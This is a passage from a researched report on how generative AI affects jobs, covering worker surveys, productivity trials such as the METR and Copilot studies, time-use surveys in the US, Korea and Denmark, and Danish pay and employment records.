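The answers about other jobs all fall between 60% and 71%, even though the questions cover different time horizons and some ask about an industry while others ask about the whole country. The answers about people's own jobs range from 10% to 30% in surveys taken within four months of each other, so they clearly depend on the wording. Two-thirds of Quinnipiac's 30% were only "somewhat" concerned, and the 10% who were very concerned match the Boston Fed figure. Workers whose jobs become obsolete can also stay employed if their employer moves them to other work.

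Even fewer workers say they expect AI to replace them outright. Ipsos polled 1,533 people in June 2026 for the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive policy organisation. According to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse*, 12% of Black workers and 4% of white workers expected AI to replace their job. The headline's two-thirds figure is harder to use because it covers workers who expect AI both to eliminate jobs and to put more pressure on those who remain.

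Presumably some people worry about losing their job to AI even though they consider it unlikely. Bracha and Tang compared their first wave with a University of Michigan survey from the same month, in which 6–7% of respondents put their chance of losing their job within five years, for any reason, above 50%. The share who were worried about AI was nearly as large, at 5%, although AI is only one of many reasons why people lose jobs.

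### Other countries, and workers' reasons

Pessimism about AI and jobs extends beyond the United States. In a Pew survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to cause job loss than job growth (Lippert and colleagues, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Americans were the third most pessimistic, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

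Another international survey found the least concern in rich countries. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* gives each country a net score for concern about AI-driven job losses. The Philippines scored +61 and India +40, while Sweden scored −44 and Denmark −42. High-income countries as a group scored −20 and low-income countries +7. The two surveys may not conflict, because people can expect AI to reduce jobs without being troubled by it. A Dane who expects AI to cut jobs might not worry if unemployment benefits are generous and new work is easy to find. The article links fear of AI to financial insecurity.

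None of these polls shows why people expect fewer jobs. Interviews could, but the available ones cover only what people expect AI to do to their tasks. *AI in Money Matters* (2025) summarises workshops in which Woodruff and colleagues interviewed knowledge workers from seven industries. The dominant belief was that generative AI would mainly take over menial tasks. Someone who believes this might conclude that the office will need fewer people, or that everyone will have more time for interesting work. Few participants could have seen an employer choose between these outcomes before Woodruff and colleagues published their study in 2024.

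### Bias or consistent forecast?

Some of the gap between the two expectations could be wishful thinking, but it need not be, as the example of the department of 100 showed. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics who commented on the results for Quinnipiac University, observed that people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it. Psychologists have found this kind of optimism about many other risks. But the size of the gap in a poll is only weak evidence of whether workers are biased.

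Suppose everyone in an industry believes one in twenty of them will lose their job to AI. They should all say yes if a poll asks whether there will be layoffs, but they can all reasonably say they don't expect to lose their own job, because each has a 95% chance of keeping it. The poll would show a 100-point gap between the two questions even though everyone's answers were consistent.

Attrition makes the two answers even easier to reconcile. In the department of 100, twelve people leave in a typical year. If that 12% rate continued and the manager replaced nobody, 53 people would remain after five years, so the manager could cut the department by almost half without dismissing anyone. An industry can't shrink this fast through attrition, because many people who leave one employer join another in the same industry. If 5% of workers retire or change industry each year, attrition could shrink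 the industry by at most about 23% over five years. That is still a much larger contraction than most people who worry about efficiency gains have in mind.

To detect bias, a pollster would need to ask each worker for the percentage chance that they will lose their own job and the percentage of workers in their industry they expect to lose theirs. The two averages should be equal across a representative sample of the industry. If the first were lower, workers would be too optimistic about themselves or too pessimistic about others. The surveys above don't allow this comparison because they record agreement, worry or rough likelihood.

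The surveys offer indirect evidence that workers consider their circumstances when they judge their own risk from AI. Their answers about their own jobs vary sensibly with the work they do, and would hardly vary if people simply refused to imagine bad news about themselves. The Philadelphia Fed subtracts the percentage who disagree with each statement from the percentage who agree. On whether AI is affecting their own job, workers in information, professional and business services scored +7, and construction workers scored −41. People with postgraduate degrees scored +1, and those with no more than a high school diploma scored −35. Gallup's higher figure for employees of AI-adopting organisations fits this pattern. Workers in all groups could still be underestimating their own risk.

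If employment shrinks through reduced hiring, newcomers should also worry more than established staff. There are signs of this in the Philadelphia data, where people less than a year into their job scored −17 on the own-job statement and those with more than ten years scored −30. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of Generation Z (adults born from 1997 onwards) expected fewer opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. However, Pew found almost no difference between adults under 30 and those aged 30 to 64. Young people may also be more pessimistic for reasons other than their greater exposure to hiring cuts.

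The best evidence of real optimism comes from questions about a person's whole career. beSpacific's *US Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* reproduces a Pew finding, published in early 2025, that 32% of workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities for them in the long run. That is half the share of adults (64%) who told Pew in 2024 that there would be fewer jobs in the country. Attrition explains this gap less easily, because a worker whose employer never dismisses anyone still has fewer opportunities if other employers stop hiring. Some respondents will retire before the change arrives, and others, such as nurses, may rightly expect the losses to fall on other occupations, but these reasons probably don't account for the whole difference.

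The gap in the Boston Fed survey is roughly what we should expect if respondents foresee a moderate contraction in employment, mostly through reduced hiring, and judge their own positions fairly well. Optimism probably also contributes to the gap. Their forecast is consistent, but it could still be wrong about demand.

### Horizon, news and experience

Polls differ partly because they ask about different time horizons. Bracha and Tang found that about 10% of respondents expected AI to worsen their finances within a year, and about 21% within one to five years. Pew asked about the next 20 years, which is long enough for AI to become much more capable and for most workers now over 45 to retire. A person could agree with Pew's 71% and still not expect employment to shrink this decade.

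People know their own job from experience, but much of what they know about other jobs comes from the media. JFF (2026) found that 31% of the workers and learners it surveyed looked to social media for information about AI and 27% to news articles, while only 9% looked to their employer. News outlets report an announcement of 5,000 layoffs but not 5,000 posts that employers quietly leave empty. News coverage could therefore raise the share of people who expect job losses even if employment does not change.

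EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* gives some support to this idea. Workers who don't use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than those who do to call it a threat to jobs. EIG suggests that using AI makes its limitations more obvious. Workers who were pessimistic about the availability of good jobs or about whether society values hard work, or who disliked their own careers, were 18 to 26 points more likely to see a threat. Some respondents' answers about AI may therefore reflect their general view of the economy, so it is risky to assume that the growth in pessimism since 2024 comes from what workers have seen AI do.

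This problem affects questions about experience less. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, Fortune, 2026) reports a poll of 1,250 employed adults about the years 2023 to 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI, 6% had taken a role that AI created, and 9% had received a promotion linked to AI. The 3% is probably too low, since the poll left out anyone who lost a job and had not found another. It also can't include people who missed out on jobs that employers decided not to fill. Workers often have to guess why they lost a job or got a promotion.

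In a Gallup survey, Kemp found that employees at organisations that had adopted AI were more likely to report staffing changes in either direction. Of these employees, 34% said their organisation was hiring and expanding, and 23% said it was letting people go and shrinking, compared with 28% and 16% at organisations without AI. Reports of expansion therefore exceeded reports of shrinking by similar margins in the two groups, 11 and 12 percentage points.

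At employers with 10,000 or more staff that had adopted AI, however, more employees reported cuts (33%) than expansion (30%). At employers of that size that had not adopted it, 23% reported cuts and 36% reported expansion. These figures are consistent with contraction at large firms, but AI need not be the cause. Large adopters may be concentrated in industries that were already cutting staff after heavy pandemic-era hiring. Gallup's response options also give employees no clear way to report attrition.

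### Effects on saving, pay and training

Expectations about AI can affect the economy even if they turn out to be wrong. In the Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) analyzed the same survey that Bracha and colleagues used. They found that workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings over the following year. Economists usually expect the opposite, that people who fear for their job will save more while they still have a wage.

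The estimate holds constant many other characteristics, including whether the person had already been saving less. Even so, fear of AI may not be what changes people's plans. Chapleau and colleagues suggest that the worried workers may already have been in financial trouble, or expecting it, and so less able to save. In 2025, respondents who could no longer afford what they had bought the year before were twice as likely to expect to save less as those who feared losing their job to AI. All these answers describe plans, which nobody checked against bank balances.

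Workers' confidence in their own productivity may affect pay. Bracha and colleagues estimate that 14% of the workers who felt much more productive were more likely to ask for a raise because of AI, compared with 3.1% of the neutral group. If employers agree to such raises, part of the efficiency gain goes to the remaining staff, leaving less for price cuts that could protect headcount. But only 6% of the sample felt this productive, so any effect on wages across the economy is probably small for now.

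Students' choices are harder to interpret. If fewer students train as programmers because they expect AI to shrink the occupation, employment of young programmers could fall a few years later even if employers wanted as many as before. Weak hiring of graduates would also put students off, whether it was caused by AI or high interest rates. Enrolment figures alone therefore can't show whether students are responding to a contraction that has already begun or to one they only expect.

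## Controlled trials of AI at work

Efficiency gains from AI can shrink a team only if AI saves its members time. Workers' impressions are a poor guide to whether it does, so researchers run trials. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who may use AI. The groups with and without it should then be alike on average, so a large difference in their output probably comes from the AI. In a staggered rollout, an employer gives AI to some staff earlier than others, and researchers compare how each group's output changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Rollouts provide weaker evidence because managers may start with the teams they expect to do best.

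### The trials that set expectations

Noy and Zhang (2023) asked 453 professionals to do short writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases and reports, and gave a random half of them ChatGPT. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cut the time taken by about 40% and raised the quality of the work by about 18%.

A 40% saving on one task is a much smaller saving on a whole job. Someone who spends ten hours a week on such documents would save four hours, or 10% of a 40-hour week. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), a review for the International Labour Organization, suggests that much of the speed gain on simple tasks may come from "passive pasting", where workers hand in the AI's text almost unchanged. In a real office, a colleague might have to correct that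 text later, which would cancel some of the saving.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied real work over a longer period, using data on 5,172 customer-support agents at a Fortune 500 company. In stages, the company gave agents a tool that suggested replies during live chats. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, while customer satisfaction stayed about the same. New staff also became much less likely to quit.

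Programmers were the next large group studied. GitHub Copilot originally suggested code as a programmer typed. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to build a small web server, and those with Copilot took 55.8% less time than those without it, equivalent to producing about 126% more per hour. Cui and colleagues (2025) analysed three randomised field experiments with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week, about a fifth of the gain on the web server.

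Even 26% may be high for some workplaces. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites separate estimates that access to Copilot raised the number of pull requests by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it. Ordinary programming involves a lot of reviewing, reading and discussion, which a tool that completes lines of code does little to speed up.

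Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On a set of 18 tasks that involved developing and marketing a new shoe, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. The study is best known, however, for a different task, on which AI hurt consultants' performance.

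Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed another task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet seemed to give the answer, but details in the interviews changed it. About 84% of consultants without AI answered correctly, and the rate was 19 percentage points lower among those with AI. Fruits and Stout explain that people relied too much on plausible but incorrect output.

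Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven pattern of abilities a "jagged technological frontier", because AI can do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person. Today's models might well solve the brand problem. But a firm that cuts staff because of the shoe result still needs to know which of its tasks resemble the brand problem, and it may find out only after letting go of the people who would have caught the errors.

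### Novices and experts

In customer support, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues per hour with AI, more than twice the average gain. The weaker writers in Noy and Zhang's trial also improved most. The usual explanation is that AI passes on methods that good workers already use. New support agents get suggested replies much like those an experienced colleague would write, but experienced agents learn little from them.

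Experts may also know things that the AI doesn't. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that the gains in the Copilot experiments went mostly to junior developers, and that senior developers who knew their codebase well sped up little or not at all. Such a developer may remember why a strange-looking line of code is there, and explaining this to the tool can take longer than making the change.

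In other trials, the strongest workers benefited most. Merola and colleagues describe a telemarketing experiment in which AI identified promising customers and people tried to persuade them. The better salespeople gained, but the weaker ones could suffer because they were left with mostly difficult cases. In a trial with entrepreneurs, AI advice had little effect on average because it helped high performers and harmed low performers. The advice was generic, and the stronger entrepreneurs seem to have been better at adapting it to their own businesses.

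Novices therefore seem to gain most when they can use the AI's output with little change, and experts when the output needs to be judged or adapted. The gains also depend on knowing one's own limits. In an experiment by Caplin and colleagues (2024), in which people judged others' ages, low-ability participants gained most if they knew they were bad at the task and relied on AI accordingly.

Everyone in these trials already had a job, so the trials can't show whether AI will add entry-level jobs, as Autor and Thompson think it may in programming, or eliminate them, as Amodei warned. Junior hiring has, however, fallen at some firms that adopted AI.

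### Slower but feeling faster

In a 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly an hour or two long, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

This gap of roughly 40 percentage points matters for employment because employers often learn about productivity by asking their staff. If AI cut the time per task by 20%, 80 such developers could do the work of 100. By METR's measurement, the same work would have taken 119. A manager who trusted the developers' impressions could therefore have cut a team that needed more people.

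The trial covered few people, all of them experts working on code they knew well. The Copilot experiments also found little benefit for such people. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes part of the misjudgement to inexperience with AI tools. The tools dated from early 2025, before agents could work alone for hours.

METR began a new trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new recruits. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR still thinks the developers were probably faster with AI by then, and that the trial underestimated the speedup.

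Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for the trial. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, so it saves 31% overall. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

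METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. Developers who used agents found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they would do something else while the agent worked. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, which left gaps in the comparison.

METR is now considering running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, or giving all developers the same fixed tasks. It could also have each developer work entirely with or entirely without AI. Under that last design, developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but the most enthusiastic AI users would be even less likely to sign up.

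### Agents in 2026

Randomised evidence lags behind the technology. In May 2026, METR (2026) noted that most relevant experiments, apart from its own two trials, dated from 2024 or earlier. The best large study of agents so far is observational.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. Developers instruct both coding agents by typing requests in a text window. The researchers estimated how many pull requests engineers using either tool in the second week of January 2026 would have merged without it. They based this estimate on the output of engineers who never used the tools, after checking how closely the two groups' output had moved together over the previous 15 months.

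| Study | Outcome | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, Copilot | Tasks completed per week | +26% | +6% to +46% |
| METR, early 2025 | Time per task | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | Time per task | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR, late 2025, new recruits | Time per task | −4% | −15% to +9% |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues, early 2026 | Merged pull requests per day | +24% | +15% to +34% |

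Microsoft's engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the 24% gain is on top of any gain from those tools. It lasted for the four months of the study, whereas an earlier study of the coding tool Cursor found a gain that disappeared by the third month. The most junior and most senior engineers benefited more than those in the middle, which doesn't fit a simple account in which AI helps mainly novices or mainly experts.

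But the engineers chose whether to use the agents. If people expecting a busy spring were keener to try them, some of the extra work attributed to the agents would have happened anyway. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested their method by pretending that the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found no effect, as they should have. This makes a general flaw in the comparison less likely but can't rule out something particular to January. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the study.

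More merged pull requests can also mean more work for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers' gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the gains did. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers plan the work before giving it to agents and check all of the agents' output. They consider agents suitable for straightforward, well-described tasks but not for complex ones.

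Researchers can also study agents by estimating how long the same work would have taken without them. METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 records of sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Depending on the staff member, the estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the work took with Claude Code. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true productivity gain, partly because people give agents the tasks that agents are suited to.

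The older trials probably understate how much time AI can now save on a self-contained task. In a trial with 300 translators, Merali (2024) found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model reduced the time needed by 12.3%. Models have improved greatly since then. Fruits and Stout also report a later trial in which law students using AI finished complex assignments 50–130% faster.

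But the gains probably still shrink between an isolated task and an ordinary working week. An agent may write a report in ten minutes, for example, but the meeting about it still takes an hour. Merola and colleagues describe evidence from many firms that adopted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software. People saved time on email and drafting, but meetings and team output did not change.

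### Why counting code overstates productivity

Anthropic's figures for its own engineers are far higher than any in these trials. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By the third quarter, the amount was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the share prospectus that Anthropic filed in October. Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributions in September.

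Engineers' useful output is unlikely to have grown more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, and the two figures may not count the same thing. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. The prospectus also doesn't disclose how much of the code is used without human editing. Anthropic called the earlier eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

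One reason is that AI writes longer code. Kwa re-examined METR's early-2025 trial, in which tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, and found that they also added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If the true figure was around 1.8, developers with access to AI wrote about 50% more lines per hour but completed about 16% fewer tasks per hour. An employer who counted lines would have mistaken this drop in productivity for a large gain.

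Another reason is that programming is only part of the job. Kwa estimated what eight times as much code would mean for an Anthropic researcher's total output, using a standard economic formula:

total output = (code)^b × (everything else)^(1−b)

Here b is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If b is one half and AI helps with nothing else, total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa then accounted for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and settled on a central estimate of about 2.5. This is one person's view, and others at METR disagree.

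The difference is large when converted into jobs. Suppose a company has 800 researchers and wants the same amount of research as before. It needs 100 of them if each produces eight times as much, and 320 if each produces 2.5 times as much.

Putting 45 into the same formula gives a factor of 6.7, but this is a much less trustworthy estimate of productivity. The formula assumes a particular degree to which extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else, such as ideas and judgement, and that assumption matters more as the increase in code grows. Across a wide range of alternative assumptions, Kwa's more general model gives between 2.75 and 2.91 for an eightfold increase, but between about 3.7 and 12 for a 45-fold increase.

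Much of the extra code also does things nobody would have bothered to do before. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for viewing long agent runs and a tool for drawing a diagram of a project's tasks. Some of this work is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably not have paid anyone to spend four years on those fixes, so AI didn't necessarily eliminate four years of employment.

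In a May survey, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Even these estimates may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

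### After the trial ends

A trial's design largely determines whether a gain appears as saved time or as more completed work. Noy and Zhang fixed the tasks, so faster work could only show up as saved time, which makes it easy to imagine an employer needing fewer writers. The companies in the Copilot experiments kept their developers and had plenty for them to do, so the gain appeared as more completed tasks, and a reader might naturally picture a company expanding. In neither design could the employer choose between employing fewer people and expanding.

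In the customer-support study, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour, but the effect on employment depends heavily on this choice. If customers raise the same number of issues as before, agents can handle them in 13% fewer hours. Few people contact support just because it has become cheaper to provide, so existing customers may well not raise many more issues. But the company could also offer live chat to customers who previously had only a help page, or take on more business. New staff also became less likely to quit, so attrition would shrink the team more slowly.

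Trials that randomise individuals can also miss effects on their colleagues. If developers with Copilot submit more code and developers without Copilot have to review it, the reviewers get less of their own work done. This widens the gap between the groups, so the trial overstates what the company would gain by giving everyone the tool.

To measure the effect on headcount directly, researchers would have to randomly choose which departments or companies get AI, then follow hiring in both groups for several years. METR struggled to find people willing to do even half their tasks without AI when paying them $50 an hour, so few employers are likely to agree to withhold it from whole departments for that long.

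## Time-use surveys: where the saved hours go

Large surveys of workers now measure how much time AI saves in an ordinary week, including the meetings and phone calls that most trials leave out. Some also record what workers do with the time they save.

### Two per cent of American working hours

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports quarterly figures from a nationally representative online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Employed people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week estimate how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. Everyone else is counted as saving no time. By this measure, AI saved 1.4% of all working hours at the end of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

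Over roughly the same period, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of working hours in which people used AI grew from 4.1% to 6.3%. The share of workers who used it in a given week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%.

A saving of 2% looks tiny beside a trial in which ChatGPT cut writing time by 40%, but the two figures are compatible because people do most of their work without AI. Dividing the hours saved by the hours of AI use gives about 0.35, and Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, get nearly the same ratio from this survey. An hour of work with AI therefore saves about 21 minutes, and the total is:

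share of hours saved ≈ 6.3% × 0.35 ≈ 2.2%

Workers say they get as much done in an hour with AI as in 1.35 hours without it. That 35% gain is larger than the 15% for customer-support agents and smaller than the 67% implied by a 40% cut in writing time.

The average also combines users and non-users. If users work about as many hours as other people, they save around 5.5% of their time, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. So the department of 100, where everybody saved two hours, is like a team made up entirely of typical American users. In a department with the national mix of users and non-users, the time saved would equal about two jobs instead of five.

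The time saved per hour of AI use barely changed between late 2024 and mid-2026, although AI improved greatly. Total time saved grew mostly because more people used AI. Newer users may gain less than early enthusiasts did. The survey could also be missing large gains, because its top answer is "more than 4" hours, so someone whose saving grew from five hours to fifteen would give the same answer both times. In November 2024, 20.5% of users already reported saving at least four hours, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025).

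AI use has plenty of room to grow. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that 45% of American workers use AI for their jobs, but that fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them. Time savings may grow more slowly than use. The St. Louis Fed found that an occupation with 10 percentage points more of its hours assisted by AI typically saved only 1.7 points more time. If that pattern held over time, using AI in 20% of working hours would save about 4.5% of them, compared with 7% at the current ratio of savings to use. This estimate is rough at best because it compares different occupations at one moment, and the researchers later revised their 2024 results because they had changed the order of the survey questions.

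### Errors in the reports

That revision shows how fragile these answers are. People can also badly misjudge their own speed. The developers in METR's first trial, for example, believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

The American question is also hard to interpret because workers must compare their actual week with a hypothetical one without AI. Suppose an analyst uses AI to write a market summary that nobody would otherwise have written. The analyst can truthfully say that the same work would have taken four more hours without AI, although AI hasn't freed any time. Another analyst who finishes an hour early and reads the news could truthfully report no saving, since the work would still have fitted into the week without AI. The "saved" hours in the survey therefore partly reflect extra output that workers have already produced, and they may leave out some of the time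 that AI has freed.

Users may also overlook the time their AI use takes from other people. Merola and colleagues cite a study in which AI-assisted programmers contributed more code, but their teams then needed more discussion to coordinate it. A survey that records the programmer's time saving and sets every non-user's saving to zero would leave out the time teammates spent on that extra discussion.

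Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, got around these problems by using software records of how long people spent reading email and attending video meetings, and how long documents took to complete. They gave a random half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms access to Microsoft 365 Copilot for six months. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports that workers with Copilot spent less time on email but replied to as many conversations as their colleagues, and somewhat faster. At least some of the time saving is therefore real. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, ran the experiment. Workers in both groups could use other AI tools, so the comparison probably understates how much time AI as a whole saved them.

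Summarising meetings was the most common use of Copilot, but time in meetings did not fall in the same way. The researchers suspect that AI summaries make meetings more useful, and that people are as likely to respond by holding more of them, for example to brainstorm, as by holding fewer. An increase would be a small example of the Jevons paradox.

### What a saved hour can become

How a worker uses an hour saved on email affects both what researchers can observe and how many people the employer will need.

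| What the hour becomes | What the statistics show | Effect on headcount |
|---|---|---|
| More output | Higher output per hour | Depends on whether customers want the extra output |
| Better work | Often nothing, because quality is hard to measure | Probably little |
| Checking and correcting AI's output | Nothing, because the net saving is smaller than it seemed | None while the checking remains necessary |
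| Rest at work | Nothing, because the employer still pays for the hour | None until the employer notices |
| Part of a post that the employer leaves empty | Less hiring, perhaps years later | Falls |

Suh and Oh (2026), of the Bank of Korea, conclude in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* that Korean workers mainly use the time AI saves them to rest. They surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, which averages out to 1.4% across the whole workforce. They also rated their current output against a baseline of 100 for their output before they used AI. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, which means there was almost no linear relationship. Merola and colleagues report that on-the-job leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a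 share of working time.

The correlation is weaker evidence that workers rested than it may seem. A worker can use a saved hour to finish sooner or to produce more, but not both. If half of users finished sooner and the other half produced more, the people who saved the most time would not be those whose output grew most, even though AI had raised total output. Errors in people's answers also push a correlation towards zero. The reported rise in leisure is better evidence. Some users may still have been learning to use AI, since 36% said their output had fallen, and many of them said they weren't yet used to it.

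The Korean savings were also uneven. About half of users saved almost no time, while a small group saved more than 20%. A single task typically accounted for about 70% of a user's total saving. This concentration matters for employment. Five analysts who each save 20% of their time free up the equivalent of one full-time job, and if one leaves, the other four may be able to cover the work. Fifty people in different roles who each save 2% free up just as many hours, but their manager can't easily combine those hours into one job.

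### New work in Denmark

Danish workers gave a very different account of their saved time. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people in 11 highly exposed occupations: teaching, journalism, law, accountancy, software development, marketing, human resources, financial advice, clerical work, IT support and customer support. Their latest survey, from late 2024, has about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces.

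Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working hours on average, from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. These figures are approximate because people reported only a range of minutes saved and how often they used a chatbot. For example, Humlum and Vestergaard count someone who uses a chatbot weekly and saves 15–60 minutes each time as saving 37.5 minutes a week, or 1.6% of a 40-hour week.

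Three-quarters of users reported saving some time. Of these users, 85% said they had spent it on other job tasks and 29% on more of the task that AI had sped up. Only 7% said they took more breaks, and 6% said they had more leisure time.

The answers add up to more than 100% because people could choose several, and they don't measure how much time went to each use. Someone who spent ten minutes on another task and fifty minutes resting would count towards the 85%, so that figure is not a share of saved hours. Some people may also have been reluctant to report resting in a survey that arrived through the official digital mailbox. The Danish and Korean results therefore conflict less than they appear to.

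AI also created work. Among users whose employer did nothing to promote chatbots, about 8% had taken on entirely new tasks because of them. The figure was about 17% where employers encouraged their use, provided a company chatbot or offered training. Of the new tasks related to AI:

- About 42% involved producing content or ideas, such as prompting a chatbot for marketing copy and refining the results.
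- About 35% involved checking AI's output or making sure people used it properly. Many teachers, for example, now try to detect homework written by AI.
- About 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Legal professionals wrote policies on its use, and software developers adapted coding assistants to their projects.

Even among people who had never used a chatbot, 4% reported more work because of AI, and among teachers the figure was 10%.

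These are new tasks of the kind that Acemoglu and Restrepo think can restore demand for labour. But the survey counts people with new tasks, not the hours they spend on them, so it can't show whether the new work offsets the time saved. Some of the new work may also be temporary. Writing a law firm's first AI policy is a one-time task, and checking AI output may take less time as AI becomes more reliable.

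### Danish pay and employment records

Statistics Denmark linked the survey to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard could therefore test whether AI had affected employment by December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. They used difference-in-differences to compare AI users with non-users in the same occupation, and workplaces that encouraged its use with those that did not.

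Users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, and other users about 4% more. But these gaps existed before ChatGPT. The estimated effects on earnings and recorded hours are close to zero, and the confidence intervals exclude average effects larger than 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard found no detectable gain in earnings even for people who used chatbots daily or saved more than an hour a day. About 98% of users said that AI had not changed their earnings.

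The comparison of users with non-users can't detect every job loss, because everyone in the survey still worked in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024. The workplace comparison fills much of this gap because it follows everyone who worked at a workplace before ChatGPT, including people who later left. It shows no effect on their hours. Total hours, hiring and departures also changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged AI than at those that didn't. The estimates for total hours again exclude effects larger than 2%.

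That limit is too loose to rule out a fall in employment as large as the time savings. Workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use were 36 percentage points more likely to have used one, and users saved about 3% of their hours. Even if every saved hour had become lost employment, workplaces that encouraged use would have shrunk by only about 1% relative to the others. The study is still strong evidence against large job losses by the end of 2024.

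The same records bear on the fear that AI is replacing junior staff. In Denmark, as in the United States, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen in several exposed occupations. Their share of employment dropped by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from about 8%. The drop was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged AI, and the estimates rule out an additional fall there of more than a third of a point. Since about 43% of workplaces encouraged AI, such encouragement could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), less than a quarter of the decline.

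Something else, such as the state of the economy, must therefore account for most of the decline. AI could still contribute indirectly. If employers that had not yet adopted AI stopped hiring juniors because they expected it to do the work soon, young people's share would fall at workplaces with and without AI, and comparing the two would not show AI's effect. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause.

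Chatbot users did, however, become more likely than non-users to have moved into their current occupation since ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, the difference in hours worked in that occupation equaled 4% of a full-time job. The difference was clearest in IT support and, to some extent, clerical work, but did not appear among teachers and accountants, who need years of formal education. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may help people enter occupations where they lack experience, but acknowledge that people who have just changed occupation may simply find chatbots more useful.

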